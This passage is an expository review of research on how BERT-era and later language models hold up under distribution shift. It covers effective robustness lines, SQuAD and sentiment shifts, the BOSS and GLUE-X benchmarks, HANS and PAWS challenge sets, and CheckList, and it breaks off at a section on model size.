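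### Why OOD accuracy might follow a line at all

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such trends on a much larger scale. They trained more than 3,000 image models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and found close fits on many shifts. One was the shift from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, to CIFAR-10.2, a later reconstruction of it. Across 1,060 models, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in probit-scaled OOD accuracy (R² = 0.997). Training a model for longer or on more ID data moved it only along the line.

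They also give a toy model that shows how a line could arise. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs in class y scatter around a central point yμ, with the same spread σ in each of d dimensions. A shift moves the centre and changes the spread:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ,

where Δ is a random direction of length 1 and α, β and γ are positive constants. A linear classifier with weights θ outputs the sign of θ·x. Its ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ|θ|), where Φ is the normal cumulative function. Putting μ′ and σ′ into the same expression gives

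Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / |θ|).

The first term is a straight line on probit axes, with the same slope α/γ for every classifier. The second term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Every classifier therefore falls near the same line, whatever its accuracy, as long as its training contained no information about Δ.

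Pretraining can break that last condition. If the pretraining data resemble the OOD data, they may carry information about the shift, and the second term can become reliably positive. In the image experiments, this seems to have happened only sometimes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate than others both ID and OOD. They stayed on the ordinary line on CIFAR-10.2 and satellite photographs, but followed a different one on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Miller and colleagues (2021) suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help a network cope with a new camera position but help little with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

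The theory covers linear classifiers on artificial data, so it can't predict what happens with BERT. But it makes both outcomes plausible, and researchers have to test each distribution shift separately.

### Question answering: BERT on nearly the same line as BiDAF

The best evidence for a trend among language models comes from Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They used SQuAD, a dataset in which crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and marked the answers in the text. The team closely followed the original procedure to create four new test sets, with workers writing questions about text from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. They then tested over 100 systems from SQuAD's public leaderboard on all four sets and scored them with F1, which gives partial credit for answers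 that partly overlap a reference answer.

On the new Wikipedia questions, scores fell by only 1.5 points on average, so the question-writing procedure had changed little. The average drops were 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The paper's graduate-student and postdoc authors also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their average score fell by 0.1 points on the *New York Times*, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. Unlike on ReCoRD, harder questions therefore can't explain most of the systems' losses.

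On probit axes, the systems' scores fell close to a straight line for each of the three shifts, with R² values between 0.94 and 0.96. The paper's full tables include both BERT-type and older systems, so readers can check whether the two groups share a line. The table below gives F1 scores for seven systems. BiDAF is an LSTM-based reader from 2016, and MARS dates from June 2018, a few months before BERT. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks.

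| System | SQuAD | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.7 | 82.6 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| DNET (ensemble) | 86.7 | 83.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| BERT-Independent | 86.7 | 83.5 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| MARS (ensemble) | 89.8 | 86.2 | 77.9 | 73.5 |
| BERT Base (InfoWord baseline) | 90.9 | 88.3 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
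| BERT Large (baseline) | 92.7 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |

BERT Large beats BiDAF by 24.6 points on Amazon, but its higher SQuAD score accounts for nearly all of that gain. Starting from BiDAF's scores and following the paper's fitted slope up to BERT Large's SQuAD score gives an expected Amazon score of 79.6, which is 1.2 points below the actual score. The same calculation gives 79.9 for Reddit, where BERT Large scored 81.2, and 89.8 for the *New York Times*, where it scored 90.6. So BERT Large is about one point better on each shift than a BiDAF-like system with the same SQuAD score would be. The true difference could be somewhat larger, because the paper's slopes were fitted to all the systems, including BERT.

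Comparisons between systems with equal SQuAD scores support the same conclusion. BERT-Independent beats the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader by 5.2 points on Amazon, but it only ties there with DNET, which appears to predate BERT and does better on Reddit. BERT-Independent is unusually weak for a BERT system, so it may not represent the others. Results are also mixed for MARS and BERT Base, whose SQuAD scores are about a point apart. BERT Base leads by 3.6 points on Amazon but by only 0.2 on Reddit. Overall, BERT-type systems lie on roughly the same line as the older ones, perhaps a little above it on Amazon.

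The testbed also includes a model from the same family as DocQA, the older reading-comprehension model in the 2020 study. The testbed model scores 81.0 on SQuAD and 65.8 on Reddit. Starting from those scores, the Reddit slope gives an expected Reddit score of 81.3 for BERT Large, close to its actual 81.2.

Some systems are far from the line. XLNet, another pretrained transformer, had the highest SQuAD score, 95.1, but fell to 84.4 on the *New York Times*, while a variant called XLNet-123 went from 94.9 to 92.8. Miller and colleagues (2020) could not attribute XLNet's drop to differences in punctuation. Delphi, a system trained on six question-answering datasets instead of one, was above the line. It scored 88.0 on Reddit, compared with 84.9 for XLNet-123, which had almost the same SQuAD score. Several other systems trained on the same six datasets stayed near the line.

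### A larger testbed, but only of transformers

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues extended this work to more than 350 models and 16 datasets in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022). They used SQuAD as the ID dataset and the other 15 as OOD tests, including the four sets from 2020 as well as school exams, trivia questions and medical articles. They plotted each model's SQuAD score against its average score on the other 15, again on logit axes.

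In many cases the SQuAD score alone determined the average OOD score. Awadalla and colleagues compared encoders such as BERT (which read a whole text at once), decoders such as GPT-2 (which predict text from left to right), and models that combine the two. After fine-tuning with the same kind of output layer, all three kinds were equally robust for a given SQuAD score. Two training methods designed to improve robustness made no difference at a given score, and model size made little. The main exceptions were models that worked from a prompt, with at most a few solved examples and no fine-tuning, which did better than the trend. The team acknowledges that the three kinds of model had different pretraining data, which weakens the architecture comparison.

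Every model in the testbed is a pretrained transformer, with no BiDAF, ConvNet or bag-of-words model for comparison, so this result does not refute the 2020 claim. The baseline consists of fully fine-tuned transformers, so their effective robustness averages about zero by construction. A score of zero means that a model is no more robust than other pretrained transformers. The plot would look the same even if pretraining had made the whole family much more robust than the earlier models.

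The results behind the average also vary by dataset. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions, improvements on SQuAD came with smaller OOD improvements than on the other datasets. On DROP, which tests reasoning over paragraphs, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD and then rose quickly, so a single straight-line fit would give inaccurate robustness estimates for many models.

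### Are pretrained models simply more accurate?

These results suggest an argument against the 2020 study's main finding:

1. Pretrained transformers are more accurate than earlier models on ID data.
2. ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy, whatever the model.
3. So pretraining adds nothing to robustness beyond what comes with higher accuracy.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated something like this explanation, that smaller generalization gaps reflect higher accuracy. They called it "flawed" because higher accuracy had not reliably led to smaller gaps in their own work or in earlier work. This reply isn't strong enough, because whether the gap shrinks as accuracy rises depends on the slope of the trend. On unscaled axes, the SQuAD-to-Amazon line has a slope of 1.36, so each extra point on SQuAD comes with 1.36 points on Amazon and shrinks the gap by 0.36 points. BiDAF's gap on Amazon is 21.0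 points and BERT Large's is 11.9, but both systems lie close to the same line, so higher accuracy can be enough to explain a much smaller gap.

Even if the argument is right and pretraining improves results on unfamiliar text only by raising accuracy everywhere, that is still a good reason to use it for classifying such text. The dispute is about whether transformers have a separate advantage on unfamiliar data.

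A direct test needs a transformer and an earlier model with the same ID accuracy. The study's models provide one when they train on IMDb and take their test on SST-2:

| Model | IMDb (ID) | SST-2 (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec ConvNet | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| GloVe ConvNet | 91.0 | 80.0 |
| GloVe LSTM | 91.3 | 79.9 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 | 87.6 |

BERT Base is less than a point ahead of the others on IMDb but between 4.6 and 7.7 points ahead on SST-2. ID accuracy could explain even the smallest of these leads only if each point on IMDb were worth almost six points on SST-2. Among the seven earlier models, a linear fit on IMDb accuracy explains only about 6% of the variation in SST-2 accuracy, largely because the word2vec LSTM does so badly on SST-2. The second premise is false for this shift, and BERT Base has an advantage that its ID accuracy doesn't explain.

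How much weight can one comparison bear? Sampling error is probably not the problem. Even if the SST-2 test set had only 1,000 sentences, a lead of 4.6 points would be nearly three standard errors. Variation between training runs is more worrying, since the study reports one score per model and a ConvNet trained again might do several points better or worse. (For transformers the danger may be smaller: Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa Large several times with different random settings and found no substantial difference in robustness on average.)

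Yelp has two more near-matches, and their results conflict. When trained on reviews of American restaurants, the GloVe ConvNet scores 91.2% on that cuisine and BERT Base 90.8%, but on the other three cuisines the ConvNet averages 89.5% and BERT Base 91.5%. When both are trained on reviews of Chinese restaurants, BERT Base scores 1.4 points higher on that cuisine but averages a point lower on the others, at 89.1% against 90.1%. Differences this small could be noise. STS-B has no near-matches, because every earlier model scores at least five points below BERT Base on ID data from every source.

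The argument therefore fits the question-answering results but fails on the one film-review shift where the study allows a close comparison. Both results could be right. SQuAD has tens of thousands of training questions on varied subjects, and the older systems in that testbed came from teams competing for first place on a leaderboard, while the 2020 study's LSTMs and ConvNets were standard designs tuned only for ID accuracy. Perhaps well-engineered older models lose less accuracy when the data change, though nobody has tested this directly.

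### When ID accuracy stops predicting OOD accuracy

Effective robustness is meaningful only where ID and OOD accuracy follow a trend, and even image models don't always show one. Miller and colleagues (2021) found no clear line on Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue images from a hospital not seen in training. Models with about 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's images. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit (R² = 0.44), but R² rose to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images. Their toy model predicts this, because its linear trend depends on the shift leaving that pattern unchanged apart from its overall scale.

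Shortcuts also seem to make OOD performance harder to predict. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that try to predict it. On image data, these failed where a strong shortcut linked an irrelevant attribute to the label. They did not fail in this way on the separate categories of PACS, an image dataset, where there was no strong shortcut. Accuracy can mislead when a shift also changes how common each label is, because a model can keep a high accuracy by favouring the common labels. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) recommends F1 in such cases. For text, *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* found three relations between ID and OOD scores on harder shifts, and only one was a straight line.

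Like ID accuracy, perplexity can be an unreliable guide to OOD accuracy. Perplexity is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct output. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracks a model's accuracy and perplexity during training. The two improved together on ID data but not on OOD data, where the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities.

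In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) pose the most direct challenge to effective robustness as a general property. They fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples from one of two textual-entailment datasets, and periodically tested each model on that dataset and seven others during training. For each OOD dataset, they fitted a curve to predict the OOD score from the ID score, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The difference is a form of effective robustness that uses other points in the same model's training as the baseline.

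They then asked whether a model that does better than expected on one OOD dataset also does so on another. The correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, even for the same pair of datasets when the model changed, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. Raw scores can be just as uneven across datasets. After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, a test of paraphrases where chance is 50%.

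Boglioni and colleagues studied only entailment, with at most 128 training examples, and compared stages of training rather than model types. Still, their result is a reason not to treat BERT Base's lead on SST-2 as a sign of general robustness. That lead shows that BERT is more robust than a ConvNet to one shift, from long amateur reviews to short professional ones, and the Yelp figures suggest that it may not appear on another.

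## How hard the tested shifts were, and what happened on harder ones

BERT and its relatives can only show an advantage on unfamiliar text if some of that text is hard enough to cause mistakes. On three of the 2020 study's datasets (Yelp, ReCoRD and MNLI), most models' performance dropped little or not at all when the source of the text changed. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), Yuan, Chen and colleagues criticised earlier benchmarks, including the 2020 one, for using popular datasets without checking how hard the shifts between them were. Of the 2020 benchmark's datasets, their survey of earlier work lists only the sentiment ones, and their own benchmark leaves out sentence similarity, so their criticism doesn't cover STS-B, the sentence-similarity dataset on which the earlier models did worst.

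### Were the film reviews too easy?

Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, to measure how similar two datasets are. A dataset scores 100 against itself. SST and IMDb score 84.62 against each other, one of the highest scores for any pair of sentiment datasets they considered.

They also trained T5-large, a Google transformer with about 740 million parameters, on Amazon product reviews. It classified 92.69% of IMDb reviews correctly, slightly more than the 90.94% of held-out Amazon reviews. Its accuracy was only 47.38% on DynaSent, a sentiment dataset whose creators looked for examples that existing models get wrong.

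These two OOD scores aren't directly comparable, because the difficulty of a shift depends on the labels as well as the text. IMDb reviews are all positive or negative, while DynaSent also has neutral examples, so guessing gives about 50% on IMDb and 33% on DynaSent. "Neutral" may also mean different things in different datasets. In the Amazon training data, Yuan and colleagues counted three-star reviews as neutral, and such reviews often mix praise with complaints. In SST, they counted sentences that crowd workers had rated near the middle of the scale, which may express no opinion. With these neutral sentences included, SST becomes one of their hard tests, and T5 scores only 75.16% on it.

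### How BOSS chooses its datasets

The new benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one ID dataset for training and three OOD datasets for testing. The steps below show how Yuan and colleagues chose the datasets for toxicity detection, where a model labels online comments as toxic or harmless.

1. **Gather candidates.** They found seven existing datasets and made an eighth, AdvCivil, themselves.
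2. **Train on the largest and most varied one.** This was Civil Comments, with 60,000 training examples and six subtypes of toxicity.
3. **Drop datasets that are too similar to it.** AbuseAnalyzer and OLID went, with SimCSE scores of 79.60 and 76.20.
4. **Take only one dataset from each source of text.** HSOL and Implicit Hate both consist of tweets. Yuan and colleagues preferred Implicit Hate because its toxicity is harder to spot.
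5. **Test a trained model on the rest and drop the easiest.** T5 scored 80.43% on Hate Speech, a set of posts from the forum Stormfront, and between 57% and 69% on the other three, so Hate Speech went.

The table shows the final selection for all five tasks. The scores are accuracies for the first three tasks and F1 for reading comprehension. The model is T5 for every task except named entity recognition, which uses DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

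| Task | ID dataset | OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon 90.9 | DynaSent 47.4, SemEval 49.9, SST 75.2 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments 87.2 | AdvCivil 57.5, Implicit Hate 63.8, ToxiGen 68.8 |
| Textual entailment | MNLI 89.4 | ANLI 36.2, ContractNLI 37.1, WANLI 63.3 |
| Finding named entities | Few-NERD 79.9 | CoNLL 69.1, E-NER 48.0, WNUT 45.5 |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD 93.1 | AdvQA 51.2, NewsQA 63.8, SearchQA 37.5 |

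Yuan and colleagues made exceptions to the third step. AdvCivil has a similarity of 95.17 to Civil Comments because they made it by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments from that dataset. Three people then removed examples whose meaning or label had changed. AdvQA has a similarity of 96.29 to SQuAD because people wrote its questions to expose the weaknesses of models trained on SQuAD.

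The exceptions are reasonable, but they show that similarity is a poor guide to difficulty. Among the seven OOD candidates for reading comprehension, AdvQA is the most similar to SQuAD and the second hardest for T5. The group of test sets that Miller and colleagues built in 2020 is the least similar, with a score of 42.83, yet T5 does better on it (89.02 F1) than on any other candidate, and Yuan and colleagues discarded it as the least challenging. A SimCSE score of 84.62 is therefore weak evidence that the shift from SST to IMDb is easy, and models' high accuracy on that shift is much better evidence.

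### Three relations between ID and OOD scores

Effective robustness depends on a trend that links ID and OOD scores, and on BOSS that trend often isn't a straight line. Yuan and colleagues trained T5 and DeBERTa in three sizes each. They varied the amount of training data, the length of training and the number of parameters that training could change, then plotted OOD scores against ID scores. They describe three patterns:

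- **Linear.** OOD scores rise steadily with ID scores. This happened for named entities, sentiment and two of the three toxicity sets, although the sentiment plots need two lines, a shallow one for the smallest T5 and a steeper one for the larger versions.
- **Piecewise linear.** OOD scores rise slowly up to a turning point and then quickly. This happened for reading comprehension.
- **V-shaped.** OOD scores fall as ID scores rise, then recover after a turning point. This happened for textual entailment.

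AdvCivil fits none of these, because scores on it fell as scores on Civil Comments rose.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the last two patterns to shortcuts. A model learning SQuAD may first pick up cues that work only on that dataset, and then learn more about the task itself. In entailment, one shortcut is to check whether the two sentences share many words. A weak model hasn't learned this shortcut, a middling one relies on it, and a strong one can do without it, which would produce a V.

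This is plausible, but they didn't test what the models had learned at each stage. They also removed outliers by hand before fitting the lines, which makes the patterns look cleaner than they are in the data. The V-shape is still a problem for anyone who compares models by ID accuracy, because a less accurate older model could beat BERT on OOD data if BERT was near the bottom of the V.

### The case against choosing the hardest test sets

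The last step of BOSS's procedure keeps the datasets on which a model does worst, so large performance drops on BOSS result partly from how the datasets were chosen. The drops show that hard shifts exist, but not how often a developer would encounter one.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, make a related objection and cite BOSS as an example of a benchmark built from especially hard samples. In their hypothetical example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, an apparent drop of 15 points on each. If the same model would score 80 on B after training on B, and 70 on C after training on C, then training on A instead lowers its score on B by only 5 points and raises its score on C by 5.

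If s(A, B) is again the score of a model that trains on A and takes its test on B, they define

source drop = s(A, A) − s(A, B) and target drop = s(B, B) − s(A, B).

It follows that

source drop = target drop + [s(A, A) − s(B, B)].

The bracket measures how much harder B is than A for a model trained on the right data. Most studies report only the source drop, which combines this difference with any real lack of robustness. For example, when BERT Large is trained on CNN articles in ReCoRD and tested on Daily Mail articles, the source drop is 7.4 points but the target drop is only 1.4.

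Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark of seven tasks in which every domain has training data, so they could measure both drops. Their domains are ordinary, such as product and airline reviews, or Wikipedia articles on history and on technology. Across more than 14,000 shifts, they found that a harder test domain could often explain a large source drop, and they concluded that challenge sets tend to exaggerate the problem. They still found damaging shifts in every task, so ordinary text can reveal weaknesses in a fine-tuned model even without trick questions.

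The same check isn't possible for every dataset in BOSS, because AdvCivil, Implicit Hate and E-NER have no training set. Some of the other shifts in BOSS change several things at once. For example, ContractNLI's premises come from legal documents and average about 1,670 words, compared with 20 in MNLI. T5 scores 37% on ContractNLI, which is close to guessing, and the length of the documents may contribute as much to this low score as the legal language.

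At least four of BOSS's fifteen OOD datasets (DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI and AdvQA) are also adversarial, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial tests. In their survey, Li and colleagues treat adversarial robustness and generalization to new domains as separate lines of research, and point to a gap between adversarial robustness and realistic OOD evaluation. A later survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), still describes BOSS as a more challenging and holistic suite.

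The objection is strongest against the adversarial sets and weakest against sets such as NewsQA and Implicit Hate, which contain text people wrote for ordinary purposes. T5 lost over 20 points on each of those two.

### What broader tests found

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the training data from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and added 15 OOD test sets for eight of the tasks. They evaluated 21 pretrained models, two of them by prompting alone. Every fine-tuned model had a lower average score on the OOD tests than on the ID tests, and the overall drop was about a fifth of the ID score. BERT Base fell from 82.1 to 64.1, and the best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6.

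Yang and colleagues also gave people a few in-distribution examples and asked them to label the out-of-distribution data. The human average fell about 8%, from 87.1 to 80.1, while ELECTRA-large lost about 16%. Harder test data can therefore explain some of the models' losses, but probably not all. People beat the best model on five of the eight tasks, although the team was still adjusting the human scores for three of those five.

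Results on individual tasks also varied widely around the average. After training on SST-2, ELECTRA-large scored 94.7% on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart, compared with 92.4% for humans and 89.4% for BERT Base. CoLA, where a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, was at the other extreme. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100, humans scored 59.0 on the new test sentences, ELECTRA-large 37.9 and BERT Base 17.7.

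Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, took the opposite approach to BOSS and asked which popular tests had become too easy. They reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairs of training and test data. They fine-tuned 19 models of 60 million to 13 billion parameters on the training sets. They counted a test as too easy if at least one model scored above 90% on ID data and lost no more than 3 points on OOD data.

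Fourteen pairs met this standard, including SST-2 to IMDb and the reverse. Each row below gives the model, out of the 19, whose score fell least, so the figures are best cases rather than typical results. Scores are F1 for models trained on SQuAD and accuracy for the rest.

| Trained on → tested on | Model | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | T5-11B | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | DeBERTa-v3 Base | 91.4 | 91.1 |
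| MNLI → SNLI (picture captions) | T5-11B | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| SNLI → DNLI (dialogue) | T5-Large | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| SQuAD → TriviaQA (trivia) | OPT-13B | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| SQuAD → NaturalQuestions (Google queries) | OPT-6.7B | 91.8 | 65.6 |
| SQuAD → RACE (school exams) | T5-11B | 93.8 | 57.1 |

RoBERTa had already met the same standard on the shift from SST-2 to IMDb in the 2020 study, so later models had little room to improve there. The reverse shift, from IMDb to SST-2, was still slightly too hard for the transformers of 2020, which all lost more than 3 points.

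No reading-comprehension model passed. Some of the losses again come from harder test sets, and Gupta and colleagues' tables give enough data to calculate the share in one case. OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, scores 91.8 on SQuAD and 65.6 on NaturalQuestions when trained on SQuAD, and 80.4 on NaturalQuestions when trained on NaturalQuestions. Its source drop is 26.2 points and its target drop is 14.8. More than half of the loss is therefore a failure to transfer, which was not the case on ReCoRD.

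Nearly all of the loss on NewsQA may come from the dataset's difficulty. OPT-13B scored 66.5 on it after training on SQuAD, higher than the 60.3 that OPT-6.7B scored after training on NewsQA itself. But T5-11B scored only 23.1 after training on NewsQA, so something may have gone wrong with training on that dataset.

### Challenge sets: when every word matches but the meaning doesn't

A challenge set consists of test examples written or selected so that a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS is a challenge set for textual entailment that targets the shortcut of assuming that a premise implies a hypothesis whenever the two share their words. This shortcut usually works on MNLI. In one training example, the premise that a doctor mentioned the manager who ran does imply the hypothesis that the doctor mentioned the manager.

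Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, give this example from HANS:

- Premise: "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists."
- Hypothesis: "The manager saw the tourists."

The hypothesis repeats the last five words of the premise exactly, so the shortcut gives "entailment". But in the premise the actors saw the tourists, and the manager may or may not have seen them. A model has to work out which noun is the subject of "saw".

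PAWS does something similar for paraphrases. It includes the questions "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", which contain the same words but have different meanings. A bag-of-words model can't tell them apart. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), the usual training set for this task, two questions with the same words are nearly always paraphrases.

Both sets were still hard for much larger models. Gupta and colleagues looked at models with at least 85% ID accuracy and reported the best score on each challenge set. On PAWS it was 50.9%. HANS has three parts, and the results differed greatly between them:

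- 98.9% on "lexical overlap", where the hypothesis uses words from the premise in any order;
- 71.2% on "constituent", where it is a complete clause of the premise;
- 70.3% on "subsequence", where it is an unbroken run of words from the premise, as in the example about the actors.

Entailment models also did badly on ANLI, which people wrote to fool such models. The best scores on its three rounds were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%. Sentiment challenge sets, by contrast, had become easy. On IMDb reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment, the best model scored 94.5%.

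### Why pretrained models do better on HANS but not on PAWS

Tu and colleagues tried to explain why pretrained models had done better than others on such tests. They compared several of the transformers from the 2020 study with ESIM, the older entailment model, and with a BERT Base trained from random weights. The second comparison separates the effect of pretraining from that of architecture, which was not possible in the 2020 study.

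| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT Base, random weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base, earlier results | 84.0 | 53.8 | 90.5 | 33.5 |
| BERT Base, longer fine-tuning | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

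On HANS, where guessing gives about 50%, only the pretrained models do better than chance. The same architecture scores 49.9% without pretraining and 62.5% with it. On PAWS, pretraining doesn't help BERT Base, which does slightly worse than ESIM and the randomly initialised BERT. The PAWS test has only 677 pairs, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little, but pretraining shows no clear advantage like the one on HANS.

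Tu and colleagues' proposed explanation is that pretrained models are better at learning from a small number of training examples that contradict the shortcut, and that they don't work out unseen patterns for themselves. In 727 of MNLI's about 393,000 training examples, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis. Of QQP's 364,000 pairs, 247 are like those in PAWS.

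They tested this by removing more and more of MNLI's non-entailment examples, starting with those whose two sentences share the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model. Once they had removed 6.4%, most pretrained models did no better than chance, like the models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause a similar drop. This is strong evidence, because the two experiments differ only in which examples were removed.

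The results on the three parts of HANS fit the same account. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the lexical-overlap kind, and BERT Base scores highest on that part, with 75.8%, compared with 59.1% on constituent and 52.7% on subsequence. The much larger models that Gupta and colleagues tested three years later still had trouble with the constituent and subsequence parts.

PAWS is harder than HANS partly because its counterexamples are more difficult to learn from. HANS sentences were generated from a small number of templates and average 9 words. PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complex grammar. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS, accuracy quickly reached 100%. Training on nearly 12,000 PAWS examples raised accuracy to only around 90%, so the few hundred counterexamples in QQP are probably too few.

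A second experiment supports this. Training BERT Base on several related datasets together with QQP raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 of the counterexamples from QQP, the score fell to 38.2%, but when they removed 228 random pairs instead, it fell only to 44.3%. The additional datasets seem to have helped BERT learn from the counterexamples in QQP rather than substituting for them.

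The length of fine-tuning also matters. BERT Base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The table therefore has two rows for the pretrained BERT Base, with nearly the same MNLI score but HANS scores almost 9 points apart. Researchers who follow the common practice of stopping training when ID accuracy stops improving will underestimate how robust BERT can be.

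*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) had already reported a compatible result. After BERT's normal training, the researchers trained it further on examples that simple models had failed to learn reliably. This raised its accuracy on HANS but slightly lowered it on MNLI. The results were similar whether the simple model was a bag-of-words model or an LSTM, which suggests that these two older kinds of model rely on similar shortcuts.

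Tu and colleagues' results also limit the argument that models score badly on challenge sets only because the sets are hard. Models can learn both HANS and PAWS with suitable training data. On PAWS, a model trained on the right data reaches around 90% and BERT Base trained on QQP reaches 36%, so the target drop is more than 50 points. The comparison is less informative for HANS, because a model could reach 100% by memorising the templates.

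Better training data can improve accuracy on HANS even if it doesn't target HANS directly. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on WANLI, a newer entailment dataset, and the model scored 97.8% on the subsequence part of HANS and 79.1% on the constituent part. Its in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%.

### Contrast sets and CheckList

Contrast sets test a model on small groups of nearly identical examples. An expert slightly changes an ordinary test example so that the correct answer changes, for instance from "a plot that never drags" to "a plot that always drags". A model passes a group only if it gets every version right, so a model using a shortcut that ignores the changed word will fail. The share of groups a model passes is its consistency.

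Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, on ten datasets with contrast sets. Its consistency was much lower than its score on the original examples. It did better than the 2020 models on some datasets but not on others, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Their fine-tuned models' results also varied by task. The best of these models scored 95.7% on the altered IMDb reviews, almost the same as on ordinary ones, but its score dropped 9.9 points on BoolQ's contrast set.

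CheckList is closer to the way programmers test software. It has many small tests, each of one basic ability, such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events. Some check simple cases directly, some change the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, and some change it in a way that should. It has 53 tests for deciding whether two questions are duplicates.

All 19 of Gupta and colleagues' models scored above 89% on the ordinary QQP test data, but one scored only 51% on CheckList. No model reached 95% on even half of the CheckList tests, and on seven tests none got above 60%. Because the CheckList sentences are simple, the low scores are hard to explain by difficulty alone.

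Automatic adversarial attacks, where a program edits the input until the model changes its answer, were less informative. On MNLI, three of the five attacks that Gupta and colleagues tried changed the correct answer in about 40% of cases, so the model was often right to change its answer. One attack, TextFooler, seemed to fool GPT-2 XL 94.9% of the time, but this fell to 6% when they counted only attacks that preserved the correct answer and evaded a simple detector. These results give some support to the 2020 study's decision to exclude such attacks.

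### Which shifts the 2020 finding covers

BOSS, GLUE-X and the tests by Gupta and colleagues include no LSTMs or ConvNets, and neither does the question-answering testbed by Awadalla and colleagues. These studies therefore can't confirm or refute the 2020 finding that transformers lose less performance on out-of-distribution data than earlier models do.

The finding holds for reviews with the same two labels, and later models have nearly closed the gap. A developer who moves a good sentiment classifier from one kind of review to another can expect it to keep most of its accuracy. The finding doesn't extend to reading comprehension or to entailment in dialogue, where even models many times the size of BERT lose a large part of their score.

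Tu and colleagues' table compares pretrained transformers with an older model, ESIM, on tasks whose training data contain a strong shortcut. The 2020 claim holds up poorly there by the study's own measure, the generalization gap. On PAWS, ESIM's gap is 46.4 points and every pretrained transformer's is larger, up to 57.0 for BERT Base with ordinary fine-tuning. On HANS, BERT Base with ordinary fine-tuning has a gap of 30.2 points, no better than ESIM's 29.0, and clearly beating ESIM takes longer training or a stronger model. Pretraining helps against a shortcut only if the training data include enough examples that contradict it, and the number needed depends on how hard the pattern is to learn.

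## Model size and distillation

Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller generalization gaps than the smaller versions. They also found that DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, sometimes had a larger gap than BERT itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the effect of model size in two ways. In the results section, they report that larger models do not reduce the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. In the introduction, they write more broadly that pretraining larger models "does not seem to improve OOD generalization". The broader wording could mislead, because a larger model can have a bigger gap and still score higher on out-of-distribution data.

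### BERT Base and BERT Large

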